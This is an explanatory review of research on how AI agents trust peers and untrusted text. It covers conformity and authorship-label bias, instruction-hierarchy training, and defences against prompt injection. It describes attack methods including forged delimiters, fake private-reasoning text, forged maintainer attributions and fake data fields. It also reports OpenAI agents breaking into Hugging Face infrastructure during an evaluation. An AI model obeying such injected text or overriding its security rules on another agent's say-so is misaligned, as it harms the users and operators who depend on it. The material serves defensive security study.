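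Gorbett and colleagues exposed some shared errors without needing to know the right answer. They asked models separately about a claim and its opposite, such as that sixty-one is larger than seventy-two and that it is smaller. If two models accept both claims, each model must have made a mistake. On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of what a typical pair of models jointly accepted was false, after a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes. The check could prove only 2% to 11% to be false. It misses every case in which both models accept "larger" and reject "smaller", because those answers are wrong but consistent.

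### Do models believe people or other models?

How much weight a model gives to a suggested answer depends heavily on how the prompt describes its source. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) gave four models yes-or-no questions, 300 each on reading comprehension, multi-step reasoning and moral judgment. The prompt said that one, three, five or nine friends, domain experts or other language models had all given a certain answer. That answer was right about half the time under every label, so experts in this experiment were no more reliable than friends.

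The table shows how often the models gave the same wrong answer that nine peers had all given. The range in the "no peers" column is from the most accurate of the four models to the least accurate.

| Type of question | No peers | Nine other models, all wrong | Nine experts, all wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 10–12% | 16.0% | 36.5% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 4–11% | 15.5% | 39.0% |
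| Moral judgment | 13–38% | 38.7% | 63.9% |

Bajaj and Tiganj count every answer that matches the wrong peers as conformity, so on yes-or-no questions their count includes mistakes the model would have made alone. On the factual questions, nine wrong models had a modest effect compared with the "no peers" column, and nine wrong experts had a large effect. Friends had about the same effect as other models.

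In another experiment, one person and one language model gave opposite answers. The models tested changed their original answer in only 4% to 13% of cases. When the person was an expert, 81% to 95% of those changes were towards the person's answer, compared with only 28% to 40% when the person was a friend, so the other model was more persuasive than a friend.

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, seem to find the opposite. They tested 12 open-weight models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on nine tasks, from comparing line lengths to solving logic puzzles. Each model first answered alone, and only questions it got right counted. It then saw the same question along with the answers of seven scripted participants, who all gave the same wrong answer without reasons.

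When the participants had no labels, the models switched to the wrong answer 13.3% of the time. The rate rose to 17.4% when the prompt identified the model and the other seven participants as AI assistants. When the other seven were labelled as humans, it was 11.8%, not significantly different from the unlabelled rate.

Each model tended to conform most on the tasks that were hardest for the other 11. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult test with up to ten options per question, four models, including one of the largest, adopted the wrong answer in 32% to 40% of cases. Some of this may be reasonable, because a model's original answer to a hard question is more likely to have been a lucky guess, and a model that has guessed should give other answers more weight.

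The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. The human participants in Soffer and colleagues' experiment had no stated expertise, so they are closer to the friends in Bajaj and Tiganj's experiment than to the experts. In both papers, other models had about as much influence as ordinary people, or somewhat more. Credentials mattered more than whether the source was human. When Soffer and colleagues didn't tell the model whether it had passed a safety check or safety training itself, conformity was 19.6% if the participants giving wrong answers were labelled as having passed, and 6.2% if they were labelled as lacking that credential.

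Soffer and colleagues told each model that it was an AI among others "like you", and Bajaj and Tiganj did not, which may explain the small preference for AI participants. The preference mostly disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. The rates were then 8.1% for AI participants and 7.4% for human ones, neither significantly different from the unlabelled rate of 6.7%. A developer who turns off reasoning to save money may therefore bring the preference back.

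Giving more weight to an expert, or to an AI system on an exam question, can be reasonable because such sources are often more accurate. Trusting a source because of a label unrelated to accuracy is stronger evidence of bad judgment. When Soffer and colleagues told a model that it belonged to "Group Blue", it followed a wrong Blue majority 16.4% of the time on average, but a wrong Green majority only 4.2% of the time. Safety credentials are nearly as irrelevant here, because passing a safety audit is no evidence that an agent can solve a logic puzzle.

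A correct human dissenter didn't help much either. When six AI participants were wrong and one human was right, the models that answered without reasoning followed the AI majority 20.0% of the time, compared with 17.4% when all seven participants were wrong. Soffer and colleagues compare this to a human reviewer objecting to a change that several AI reviewers have approved. If that reviewer is one of the agent's principals, though, the objection carries authority, and the agent should not settle it by majority vote.

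### What happens when only the author's name changes?

Labels can also change how models judge identical text. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, used 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial story in many styles. GPT-4 wrote its own version of each passage. Then 13 language models and 556 people chose which version better matched a given style, such as a sonnet or Cockney speech.

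Without labels, the models chose GPT-4's version 49.4% of the time. They chose it 29.8% of the time when the labels were correct and 64.1% when the labels were swapped, a difference of 34.3 percentage points. For people, the difference was 13.7 points. The models still preferred text labelled as human when Haverals and Martin replaced Queneau's name with "Human-authored" and "AI-authored" labels, so his fame can't be the main cause. In a further test with 14 models as both writers and judges, the effect was 25.8 points.

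Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, asked four models how far they agreed with 4,800 statements on 24 social and political topics. They presented each statement without a source and under nine labels, including the names of the four models, "an LLM", "a person", and people of three nationalities. Without a source, average agreement was above 90%, perhaps because the same four models had written the statements. Three of the four models agreed slightly less with a statement when told they had written it, which doesn't fit a simple tendency to trust their own output.

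Attributing statements to "a person from China" caused the largest drop, lowering the agreement of DeepSeek's model by about 6 points overall and about 24 points on international politics. In one case, the model's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85% when the source was "a person" to 0% when it was "a person from China". The model explained that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. It used the label to decide what the speaker ought to think, although the task was to assess the statement.

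Both experiments concern taste or opinion, where there is no answer key, so they show that labels change models' judgments but not whether those judgments become more or less accurate. A purchasing agent that reads "this summary was written by an AI" may become more sceptical whether or not the summary is reliable.

### Do models prefer machine-written text?

When models aren't told who wrote a text, they often favour text written by other models. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), Laurito, Davis and colleagues gave models pairs of descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film, one by a person and one by a language model, and asked them to choose. Żatuchin reanalysed the data from the published version in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) and reported that all five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. People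 were closer to the models on paper abstracts, picking GPT-4's version 167 times and the human one 88 times in the original experiment.

Żatuchin also tested whether each model had an extra preference for its own writing. The same five models wrote the descriptions and chose between them, so he could compare how often a model chose its own text with how often it chose the others', after adjusting for how appealing each writer was and how much each judge liked machine-written text in general. Over 21,828 choices, the extra preference was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. A preference of 5 points or more would almost certainly have been detected. The models seem to prefer a similar kind of prose, but these data don't show that they recognise their own.

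The order of the descriptions also mattered. Where the records allowed Żatuchin to check, models decided a median of 40% of items by position, choosing the first description in both orders or the last in both orders. Laurito and colleagues showed every pair in both orders, so position didn't create the preference for machine-written text, but it could still decide the choice of an agent that reads two offers only once.

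Models can prefer machine-written prose and still rate text lower when it is labelled as AI-written, because they are reacting to style in the first case and to the label in the second. The preference for machine-written prose is not universal. In Haverals and Martin's experiment, judges who saw no labels had no preference between GPT-4 and Queneau, whose writing is probably harder to match than the average product description. A purchasing agent might favour a supplier whose agent writes fluent offers over one whose salesperson writes them by hand, even if both sell the same seal. Reducing each offer to price, dimensions and pressure rating before comparing them should remove much of that advantage.

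### What does it cost to ignore other models?

An agent that always stuck to its own answer would avoid being misled by its peers, but it would also miss their corrections. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) measured both effects. Four small open-weight models answered multiple-choice questions alone, then answered again after seeing the answers of six simulated peers. The models abandoned 62.9% of their correct answers when all six peers were wrong, and corrected 51.5% of their wrong answers when all six were right.

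Qu and colleagues conclude that models are much easier to mislead than to correct, because wrong peers raised harmful changes by 47 percentage points compared with a mixed group, while correct peers raised helpful changes by only 19. But the mixed group already steered models towards the truth, because three of its members gave the right answer while the other three each gave a different wrong one. The rates themselves are much closer, at 62.9% for harmful changes with wrong peers and 51.5% for helpful changes with correct peers. Part of the remaining gap probably arises because the questions a model initially got wrong were harder. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, followed unanimous peers almost every time, whether they were wrong (95.5%) or right (98.2%).

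Qu and colleagues asked models to reflect on the conversation and reconsider, which mostly sent them back to their original answers. When the peers were unanimously wrong, the rate at which models abandoned a correct answer fell from 63.9% to 41.2%. When the peers were unanimously right, the rate at which models corrected a wrong answer also fell, from 52.7% to 33.4%. On these figures, reflection prevents about 23 errors for every 100 cases in which the model is right and its peers are wrong, but it also prevents about 19 corrections for every 100 cases in which the model is wrong and its peers are right. If the model and its peers are equally reliable, the two situations are equally common and reflection helps slightly. Once the peers are modestly more reliable, it does harm.

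Other models often know something useful, but it is hard to tell which one to believe. In Chen's experiments, the best single model answered 85% of a set of hard exam questions correctly, but on 97% of them at least one of the 15 models was right. On the easier questions, the best model scored 92.3%, and a perfect choice of model for each question would have scored 96.7%. Chen tried four automatic methods of making that choice, and none reliably beat the best single model. In one of them, GPT-5-mini read each question and a summary of every model's strengths, and it picked the best overall model every time.

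Pooling is more useful when nobody knows in advance which model is best. The nine judges in Kohli's main test averaged 67.5% accuracy, so a developer who picked one at random would have scored 4.5 points below the panel on average. Chen also found that a group of different models beat repeated answers from a single model when their quality was similar.

As Chen argues, a vote, or any other system that only chooses among finished answers, can't be right when all of those answers are wrong. In a larger pool of 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Chen found that every model failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. The correlations between pairs of models predicted that this would happen on only 2.3%. The strongest models rarely fail on problems at this level, so faults in the answer key or the automatic grading may explain some of the 17, but Chen's argument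 doesn't depend on the exact figure.

Agents that exchange reasons could in principle do better by combining partial work into an answer that none of them had alone, which is the main argument for letting models debate. The experiments on conformity provide little evidence on this, because the peers gave only their answers, with nothing for the model to check. A bare answer is only as useful as the peer is reliable and independent. An argument or a document can be more useful, because the receiving agent can examine it even if it knows nothing about the source.

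Soffer and colleagues recommend having each agent submit its answer before discussion starts and before it sees any other agent's answer. This prevents direct copying but not errors that come from shared training or a shared source. The purchasing agent could ask the mail agent and the catalogue agent separately whether part B fits, and have each name the document it relied on. If both name the supplier's email, the purchasing agent has only one piece of evidence. A third agent reading the same email would add little, while a measurement of the seal would add more.

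## Can a model be trained or told to keep other agents' text apart from its instructions?

The purchasing agent can treat a supplier's email with caution only if it can tell where the email begins and ends in its input. Anthropic's and OpenAI's published rules give the email no authority, but developers still have to get the model to apply them. They can mark the email in the prompt or train the model to treat some text differently. Both approaches have become effective against familiar attacks, but they are less effective against attackers who keep adjusting their wording, and least effective against false statements that contain no instruction.

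### Marking the text

The simplest method is to put the untrusted text, such as an email, between two copies of a delimiter, such as a row of hash signs, and tell the model to read the text between them but not obey it. An attacker who guesses the delimiter can include it in the email, so that the rest of the email seems to come from outside the quotation. An attacker who doesn't guess it can still write persuasive instructions that the model may follow, because nothing forces the model to respect the delimiters.

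Spotlighting, which Hines and colleagues proposed in 2024, marks the whole text instead of just its edges. In one version, called datamarking, a program puts an unusual character between the words of the email, so even a sentence from the middle is marked. The prompt explains that text marked this way is only data. In another version, the program encodes the whole email, for instance in Base64, which represents text as letters, digits and a few symbols. The model decodes the email as it reads, and an instruction inside it no longer looks like something a user typed. Encoding works only with models that can decode reliably, since a misread part number would become a mistake in the order.

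Spotlighting leaves the model unchanged, while StruQ and SecAlign, two methods from the same period, add training. Sizhe Chen led the development of both. With StruQ, an application sends the model an instruction and some data in separate channels. A program puts a reserved marker before each and deletes any copies of the markers from the data, so an attacker can't forge the boundary. The developers then fine-tune (further train) the model on examples in which the data sometimes contains an extra instruction, which the correct answer always ignores.

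SecAlign trains the model on two answers for each example, one that follows the real instruction and one that follows the planted instruction. Training makes the first more likely relative to the second, so the model also learns what to avoid.

Two channels suit a program that summarises one document. But an agent has more sources, and sometimes it should follow instructions it finds in a file, as when a user asks it to work through a to-do list.

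### Training on a ranking of sources

In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a more flexible scheme called the instruction hierarchy. They ranked system messages above user messages and user messages above tool results, and trained models on examples where these messages conflict. OpenAI later added the developer role between system and user.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule formally. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the set of responses that would satisfy the i-th role, counting down from the highest. Then:

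Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that set contains at least one response, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

Each role narrows the choices left by the roles above it, and the model ignores any role whose instructions would leave none. If the system message forbids orders without a manager's approval and an email demands an unapproved order, the model ignores the email.

Taken literally, though, this rule only resolves conflicts. If the purchasing agent had no instructions about approvals, it would obey the email, because "approve the order today" wouldn't conflict with anything. OpenAI's Model Spec is stricter because it gives tool results no authority by default. A model that has learned only to resolve conflicts has therefore not fully learned the Model Spec's rule.

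Training even this much is difficult. A model may fail a test because the task was hard, not because it obeyed the wrong source. If another model grades it, the model in training can learn to exploit the grader's mistakes. A model rewarded for protecting passwords may learn to refuse every request that mentions one.

Guo and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, therefore used simple rules that a short program can check, such as including the word "kiwi" or never revealing a PIN. Each task consists of a high-ranking message with the rule, a blank space for a lower-ranking message, and the checking program. During training, an attacking model without safety guardrails fills the blank with a message meant to make the other model break the rule, checks whether it worked, and revises it within a fixed number of tries. The model in training then answers the final message several times, and reinforcement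 learning rewards the answers that kept the rule. The attacker always works against the current version of the model, so the attacks get harder as the model improves. Some tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden, such as one for a password that the system message describes as not confidential, and refusing these counts as a failure.

This training raised the average robustness of GPT-5-Mini across 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%. On an internal OpenAI set of prompt injections, its score rose from 44% to 100%, but on CyberSecEval 2, a public test that also includes injections, it rose only from 88% to 91%. The model did as well as before on science and mathematics questions, but its chat answers beat those of an older OpenAI model less often (66% of the time, down from 71%). Most of the benchmarks test conflicts between a system or developer message and a user's message, so the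 average is weaker evidence of how an agent would treat another agent's report.

When the harmless tasks were left out of training, robustness was slightly higher, at 95.7%, but the model's average score on tests for needless refusals was 83.1%, compared with 95.0% for the full training.

A model that resists every attack in a fixed set may still fail against an attacker who learns from failure. Guo and colleagues also hired 127 people to attack the models on tasks from their own set, with a bounty for success. These attackers got the original model to break its rule in 36.2% of tasks and the trained model in 11.7%, even though they made more attempts per task against the trained one (52 on average, against 33). Adding a monitor, a second copy of the model that checked each answer, lowered the figure to 7.1%. In another test, Guo and colleagues kept the trained model fixed and used reinforcement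 learning to improve the attacker, whose success rate started low and climbed throughout the training.

Written reminders add less once a model has had this kind of training. Repeating the instruction after the untrusted text, known as the sandwich defence, made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust but slightly less capable. For the trained model, the extra safeguards brought small gains in robustness with a larger loss of capability, and some reduced both.

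### When another agent's message looks like permission

In 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing an evaluation broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Some of them had mistaken messages from other agents for authorisation to override the security rules in their system messages, according to *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2026). Sizhe Chen also worked on StruQ and SecAlign.

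The October paper identifies a gap in the training data. A task has goals, which specify what to do, and constraints, which limit how to do it. In "Summarise this paper in exactly three bullets", the goal is to summarise the paper and the constraint is to use exactly three bullets. In IH-Challenge and a similar set from Nvidia, constraints conflict with goals or with other constraints, but goals never conflict with each other.

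Chen and colleagues generated 9,544 examples of the missing kind. In one, the system message is an instruction to put the user's message inside a pair of tags, and the user's message is an instruction to swap upper and lower case in the system message. The correct response is the user's instruction, word for word, with tags around it. The model has to treat that instruction as text, as the purchasing agent should treat a supplier's "approve today". A program computes the right and wrong responses, and the model is trained to prefer the right one.

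To measure the effect, Chen and colleagues divided each model's performance on tasks with a conflict by its performance on tasks without one. This ratio rose by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 points for Gemma4-12B, averaged over four benchmarks with quite different tasks. Adding the new examples to part of the Nvidia set raised the ratio by 18.0 and 10.5 points, compared with using that part alone. Average performance on tasks without conflicts barely changed.

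In one test, a Qwen model analysed a software repository whose README file contained an instruction to run an installer. The original model tried to run the installer, but after the training it summarised the repository and asked the user first.

Both models are small, and Chen and colleagues didn't test attacks designed to beat the new training. The gains may shrink against such attacks, given how much a persistent attacker achieved against GPT-5-Mini.

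### More sources than roles

Models have only a few roles, while an agent team can have many kinds of sources. At the pump manufacturer, text from the mail agent, the catalogue agent and the supplier's agent might all arrive under the tool tag, even though the staff would want to rank them differently.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, tested whether models can follow a longer ranking spelled out in the prompt. Each instruction has a number, and the prompt includes the rule that the lower number takes priority. The 853 tasks have up to 12 ranks. In a coding task, for example, one instruction may call for two-space indentation and another for four. The tasks contain no disguised attacks, and the model only has to read the numbers and follow the instructions that take priority.

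GPT-5.4 passed 39.4% of the tasks, and the best of the 13 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7%. Zhang and colleagues contrast these results with the score of over 99% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 on tests with two ranks.

Part of the difference comes from strict scoring, because a model fails a task if it misses a single winning instruction. The coding tasks have an average of six winning instructions, so a model that followed each one 86% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only about 40% of such tasks. Adding conflicts gives a better measure of the problem with rankings. Zhang and colleagues kept the number of winning instructions the same and went from six ranks with no conflicts to 12 ranks with up to 11 conflicts. Accuracy fell by 7 to 24 points, depending on the model.

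Reasoning raised GPT-5.4's pass rate on the coding tasks from 15.5% with reasoning turned off to 60.9% at a high setting. But the models were sensitive to details that should not matter. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the ranks with scores, so that the highest number took priority, GPT-5.4's accuracy on the coding tasks fell by 8.4 points. When they then changed the scores slightly without changing their order, GPT-5.4's result switched between pass and fail on 16.4% of tasks, though some of those switches may be ordinary variation between runs.

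A trusted program set the ranks in these experiments. In practice, a hostile agent could write a favourable rank into its own message, and Zhang and colleagues leave that problem to future work. A company could have its software assign the ranks and remove any that arrive from outside, much as StruQ deletes forged markers.

### Does it help to label text as a tool result?

In *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, Gros and Gleave (2026) found that presenting untrusted text as the output of a tool, even if no tool produced it, often made attacks easier. They had expected the method to protect models that already know the hierarchy, since tool results rank lowest in it.

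Gros and Gleave tested seven models as judges of other models' answers, which is close to what an orchestrator does when it grades a subagent. In one task, the judge decided whether an answer to a school mathematics problem was correct. In the others, it scored an answer from 1 to 10 or compared two answers. For each combination of judge, task and prompt layout, three attacking models ran a total of 18 searches for a text that would win a favourable verdict without containing a real answer. Each search ran for seven rounds, with feedback after every round. Gros and Gleave then tried the best text from each search on 60 new questions.

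The table shows how often the judge gave these texts a verdict of "correct" in the mathematics task. The judge's instructions were always in the system message. The warning told the judge that the answer was untrusted and might contain an attempt to manipulate the verdict.

| Judge | Answer in user message | Answer as tool result | User message, with warning | Tool result, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
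| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 60% | 2% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 75% | 97% | 65% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66% | 91% | 36% | 28% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57% | 91% | 52% | 85% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 26% | 53% | 34% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-flash | 52% | 80% | 36% | 68% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91% | 100% | 81% | 99% |

Gros and Gleave compared wrapped and unwrapped layouts 60 times across all three tasks. Wrapping clearly made attacks more successful in 29 comparisons and less successful in one, and the other 30 were inconclusive. The warning was also unreliable. It nearly eliminated successful attacks on GPT-5.4 when the answer was in the user message, but didn't help when the answer was in a tool result. In 42 comparisons with and without the warning, it clearly helped in seven and clearly hurt in three.

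An earlier and much smaller test suggested the opposite. When the SecAlign researchers put untrusted text inside a dummy tool result, simple attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded only 1% of the time. Those attacks mostly told the model to ignore its previous instructions, a phrase that models had learned to resist.

The successful texts in Gros and Gleave's mathematics task typically repeated the desired verdict and either claimed that an earlier check had confirmed the answer or posed as an authority. Gros and Gleave suggest that models accept such claims more readily in a tool result because tools are usually right in the examples models learn from. A calculator or search engine can often supply information the user doesn't have. If they are right, labelling text as a tool result makes a model less likely to follow its instructions but more likely to accept its claims. Even a judge that never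 follows instructions in tool results can still accept a report that a check succeeded. They didn't test this explanation directly, but it fits the kind of text that worked.

Comparing two answers was much safer than scoring one. In the comparison task, fewer than 10% of attacks succeeded against most models when the text wasn't wrapped, partly because the attacker didn't know whether its text would appear first or second. Some attacks in the scoring task succeeded because of a flaw in the program that read the judge's output, rather than in the model. The program recorded the first score it found, so if a judge quoted the attacker's "10" and then awarded a 1, the program recorded the 10.

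Most of the models answered without extended reasoning. When Gros and Gleave replayed the mathematics attacks on GPT-5.4-mini with medium reasoning, the success rate for wrapped answers fell to 27%, and wrapping did less harm. But the attackers had designed those texts to beat the model without reasoning, so a new search for attacks on the reasoning model would probably have achieved a success rate above 27%.

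### Why style can outweigh the tag

All of these methods assume that the model tracks which tag each piece of text carries. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested this assumption in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* by examining the internals of several open-weight models.

They used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. To train it, they took ordinary web text that contained no conversations and placed each passage in each of five role tags in turn: system, user, the model's private reasoning, its reply, and tool. The probe learned to identify which tag surrounded the passage. Because the words were the same each time, it could learn only from the tags' effects on the model's activity. For any word in a new text, the probe gives the probability that the model is representing it as, for example, user text.

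Ye and colleagues first applied the probe to a normal conversation about gardening. In the passages where the model had been reasoning, the probe correctly gave "private reasoning" an average probability of 85%. The average was 83% when they removed all the tags, and 85% when they put the entire conversation inside user tags, which mislabelled the reasoning as user text. They found the same pattern when they put messages from real users inside tool tags. In four models, the probe still gave "user" a probability of 76% to 88%, and never gave "tool" more than 20%.

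The probe responded to style even though it had learned nothing about it. The model therefore seems to represent "this has a user tag" and "this sounds like a user" in the same way, and the style has the stronger effect. This is probably because the two almost always occur together in training, so a model rarely needs to tell them apart. Anyone who writes an email can choose its style, even though developers control the tags.

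Ye and colleagues tested whether this matters for security by adding text in the style of a model's private reasoning to harmful requests. Models that had refused nearly all such requests then complied about 60% of the time on average. Forged reasoning with plausible arguments worked hardly better than forged reasoning with absurd ones. When another model rewrote the forged reasoning to keep the argument but remove the style, the attack's success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

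In a separate experiment on agents, Ye and colleagues put the same request to send a private file to an outsider in 212 different framings and hid the results in web pages that an agent had to summarise. Some framings were just a statement that the request came from the user. Across 1,000 attempts, the agent complied 2% of the time when the probe's "user" reading for the request was in the lowest group and 70% when it was in the highest. The reading is available before the model writes anything, so it could in principle be used as an alarm.

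This is a correlation, and a framing that sounds more like a user might also be more persuasive for other reasons. But the probe reading still predicted success among framings that made the same claim about who was speaking, and the rewriting experiment supports the same conclusion. The probes covered only open-weight models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, so they don't show how the largest commercial models represent roles.

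This confusion may be especially likely with text from other agents, although Ye and colleagues did not test ordinary agent reports. A subagent that runs on the same model as its orchestrator writes in the same style, so the orchestrator may partly treat the subagent's report as its own words, even if no attacker has imitated that style.

Ye and colleagues conclude that current models resist injections mainly by recognising familiar attacks. That would explain why Nasr and colleagues found in 2025 that persistent human attackers often reached success rates near 100% against models with almost perfect benchmark scores. It also suggests that patches will have side effects, because a model that learns to distrust text resembling its own reasoning will also distrust its actual reasoning if it can't tell whose it is.

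### False data with no instruction in it

Suppose a supplier's email contains text formatted to look like a second email, in which the purchasing manager confirms that part B fits. If the model reads this text as a separate message, it will treat the manager's confirmation as real and order part B, following the instruction to keep the seal in stock.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides what an agent reads into instructions, trusted data and untrusted data. In an email, the sender field is trusted data because the mail system fills it in, while the body is untrusted because anyone can write it. In an ordinary prompt injection, the model mistakes part of the body for an instruction, but in what the paper calls agent data injection, it mistakes part of the body for trusted data such as the sender field.

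Programs usually send agents such records in a structured format that uses punctuation to separate fields. Conventional software reads the punctuation exactly, so a program can neutralise forged punctuation by altering it slightly. A language model recognises punctuation by resemblance, and Choi and colleagues found that models often accepted imitations that any conventional program would have rejected, including some with the wrong symbols.

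Training against injected instructions misses these attacks because the forged email gives no order that could conflict with the principal's. The agent keeps working on the task its principal set, so a monitor that checks the agent's actions against the user's request finds no mismatch. The attack gives the agent a false belief about where a statement came from, and the agent uses that belief to decide how much credence or authority to give the statement.

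In tests with GPT-5.2 on simulated email, banking, travel and office tasks, 0.2% of 935 attacks that used injected instructions succeeded without any added defence, compared with 49.1% of 108 data injections. A detector that Meta trained to spot prompt injections flagged 326 of the instruction attacks and none of the data injections. A second tool, which checks whether an agent's actions fit its task, let through 94 of the 108 data injections. It sent the other 14 to a human, but gave the right reason for only one.

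The instruction attacks came from an older public benchmark, so the 0.2% figure partly reflects how familiar they are. Choi and colleagues wrote the data injections themselves, knowing the agent's format. A fairer comparison would give both kinds of attacker the same chance to adapt, and the gap would probably narrow.

The attacks also worked on products that people use. A stranger could post a GitHub comment containing text that Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI attributed to one of the project's maintainers, and the agents then proposed running the command it recommended. This differs from the Google case from the summer of 2026, in which a trusted account really had posted the comment. All three agents asked the user for permission before running anything, but their explanations repeated the false attribution, so a user could easily have approved. Anthropic, OpenAI and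 Google have acknowledged the reports.

One form of marking helps. Choi and colleagues added six random characters, which an attacker can't predict, to the name of every genuine field and told the model to trust only fields that carried them. This cut the attacks' success rate from 31–43% to at most 3% on single questions about structured records, but only from 49.1% to 28.7% in the agent tasks. The attacks that still worked mostly added a false item to a list, such as an extra payment in an account history, and the agent included it in a total without looking at its field names. Removing all suspicious punctuation from untrusted text also stopped most attacks, but it damaged web addresses and file paths that the agent needed. Only CaMeL, which tracks data outside the model, stopped every data injection, and only in its strictest setting.

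### Current figures

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) covers results that OpenAI added on 3 August to the GPT-5.6 system card, its report on the model's tests and risks. Attacks from the user succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time. Attacks that arrived through a tool, as another agent's text usually does, succeeded against Sol 3.77% of the time. The tool attack rates for two other versions, Terra and Luna, were 3.32% and 2.94%.

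These attacks were adapted to a defence to some extent, because they came from GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI rewarded for finding prompts that made defending models break higher-ranking instructions. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of a set of indirect injection scenarios against the earlier GPT-5.1, while human attackers succeeded in 13%. But OpenAI also used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, so the low figures for GPT-5.6 partly reflect its resistance to an attacker it was trained against. TechRepublic doesn't mention whether GPT-Red could keep revising its attacks against the finished models.

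Attacks that use forged reasoning show what such practice achieves. One of these attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against Sol. The improvement could mean either that Sol distinguishes its own reasoning from a forgery or that it has learned to recognise this particular forgery.

Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, resists indirect injection better than its predecessor. A developer can't learn from such a comparison what share of attacks still succeeds or how hard the attackers tried.

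Repeated attempts can make an attack much more likely to succeed. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which is now several generations old. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, with extended thinking on and no added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1%. If every attempt had been an independent draw, eight would have been enough to pass 78%, so some scenarios must have been much harder to break than others. A supplier's agent that sent one malicious email each working day would make 200 attempts in less than a year.

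## What can isolation outside the model guarantee?

Even if a malicious email fools the purchasing agent's model, the pump manufacturer's developers can limit what the model can do. They can use ordinary software, which doesn't follow instructions in emails, to control which text reaches which model, which tools each model can call, and where the details of each call come from.

In *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) argue for treating the model as one unreliable component of a larger system, as security engineers have long treated other software. They recommend separating instructions from data, granting only the permissions a task needs, and controlling where information flows. They expect these measures to stop a large fraction of attacks once researchers solve several open problems.

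These measures can support guarantees about actions, for example that no email can cause a payment to an account that is not in the company's supplier register. They can't guarantee that a claim such as "part B fits the pump" is true.

### Two models and a controller

The programmer Simon Willison proposed an early design of this kind in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). It divides the work between two models. The privileged model takes requests from the user and can call tools, but never receives untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes material between them.

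Suppose the staff ask for a summary of the supplier's latest email. The privileged model tells the controller to fetch the email. The controller stores it as $VAR1 and gives the privileged model only that name. When the privileged model requests a summary of $VAR1, the controller shows the email to the quarantined model and stores the result as $VAR2. The privileged model then writes "Your latest email, summarized: $VAR2", and the controller fills in the text as it displays the message. If the email contains an order to pay an invoice, the quarantined model is the only model that reads the order, and it can't make payments.

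The privileged model must not receive the summary either, because a malicious email can make the quarantined model repeat the injection in its output. Willison allows an exception when the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of categories, since the controller can check that the answer is one of them before passing it on.

Willison called his solution "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build, awkward to use, and useless if one programming mistake lets untrusted text through. In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out another weakness, which Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. For example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to find the address,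 and an injection in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The document then goes to the attacker, even though the privileged model never saw the injection.

### Fixing the plan and tracking the values

The CaMeL system, by Debenedetti and colleagues, addresses this weakness. The privileged model first writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted version of Python. A special interpreter then runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks those records against a security policy.

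In one of Willison's examples, the plan is to fetch the user's last email, have the quarantined model find Bob's address in it, and send a reminder to that address. The interpreter records that the address came from the email. If the policy requires a trusted recipient, the system sends the reminder only when the user already trusts that address. If the address isn't already trusted, the system can ask the user.

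The fixed plan prevents the email from adding a step, such as forwarding the inbox to a stranger. The tracking is still necessary because the email can supply a harmful value for a step already in the plan. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that sends today's schedule to the user's boss. Fixing the plan doesn't stop an injection in the calendar from changing what the message says.

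### The least trusted input

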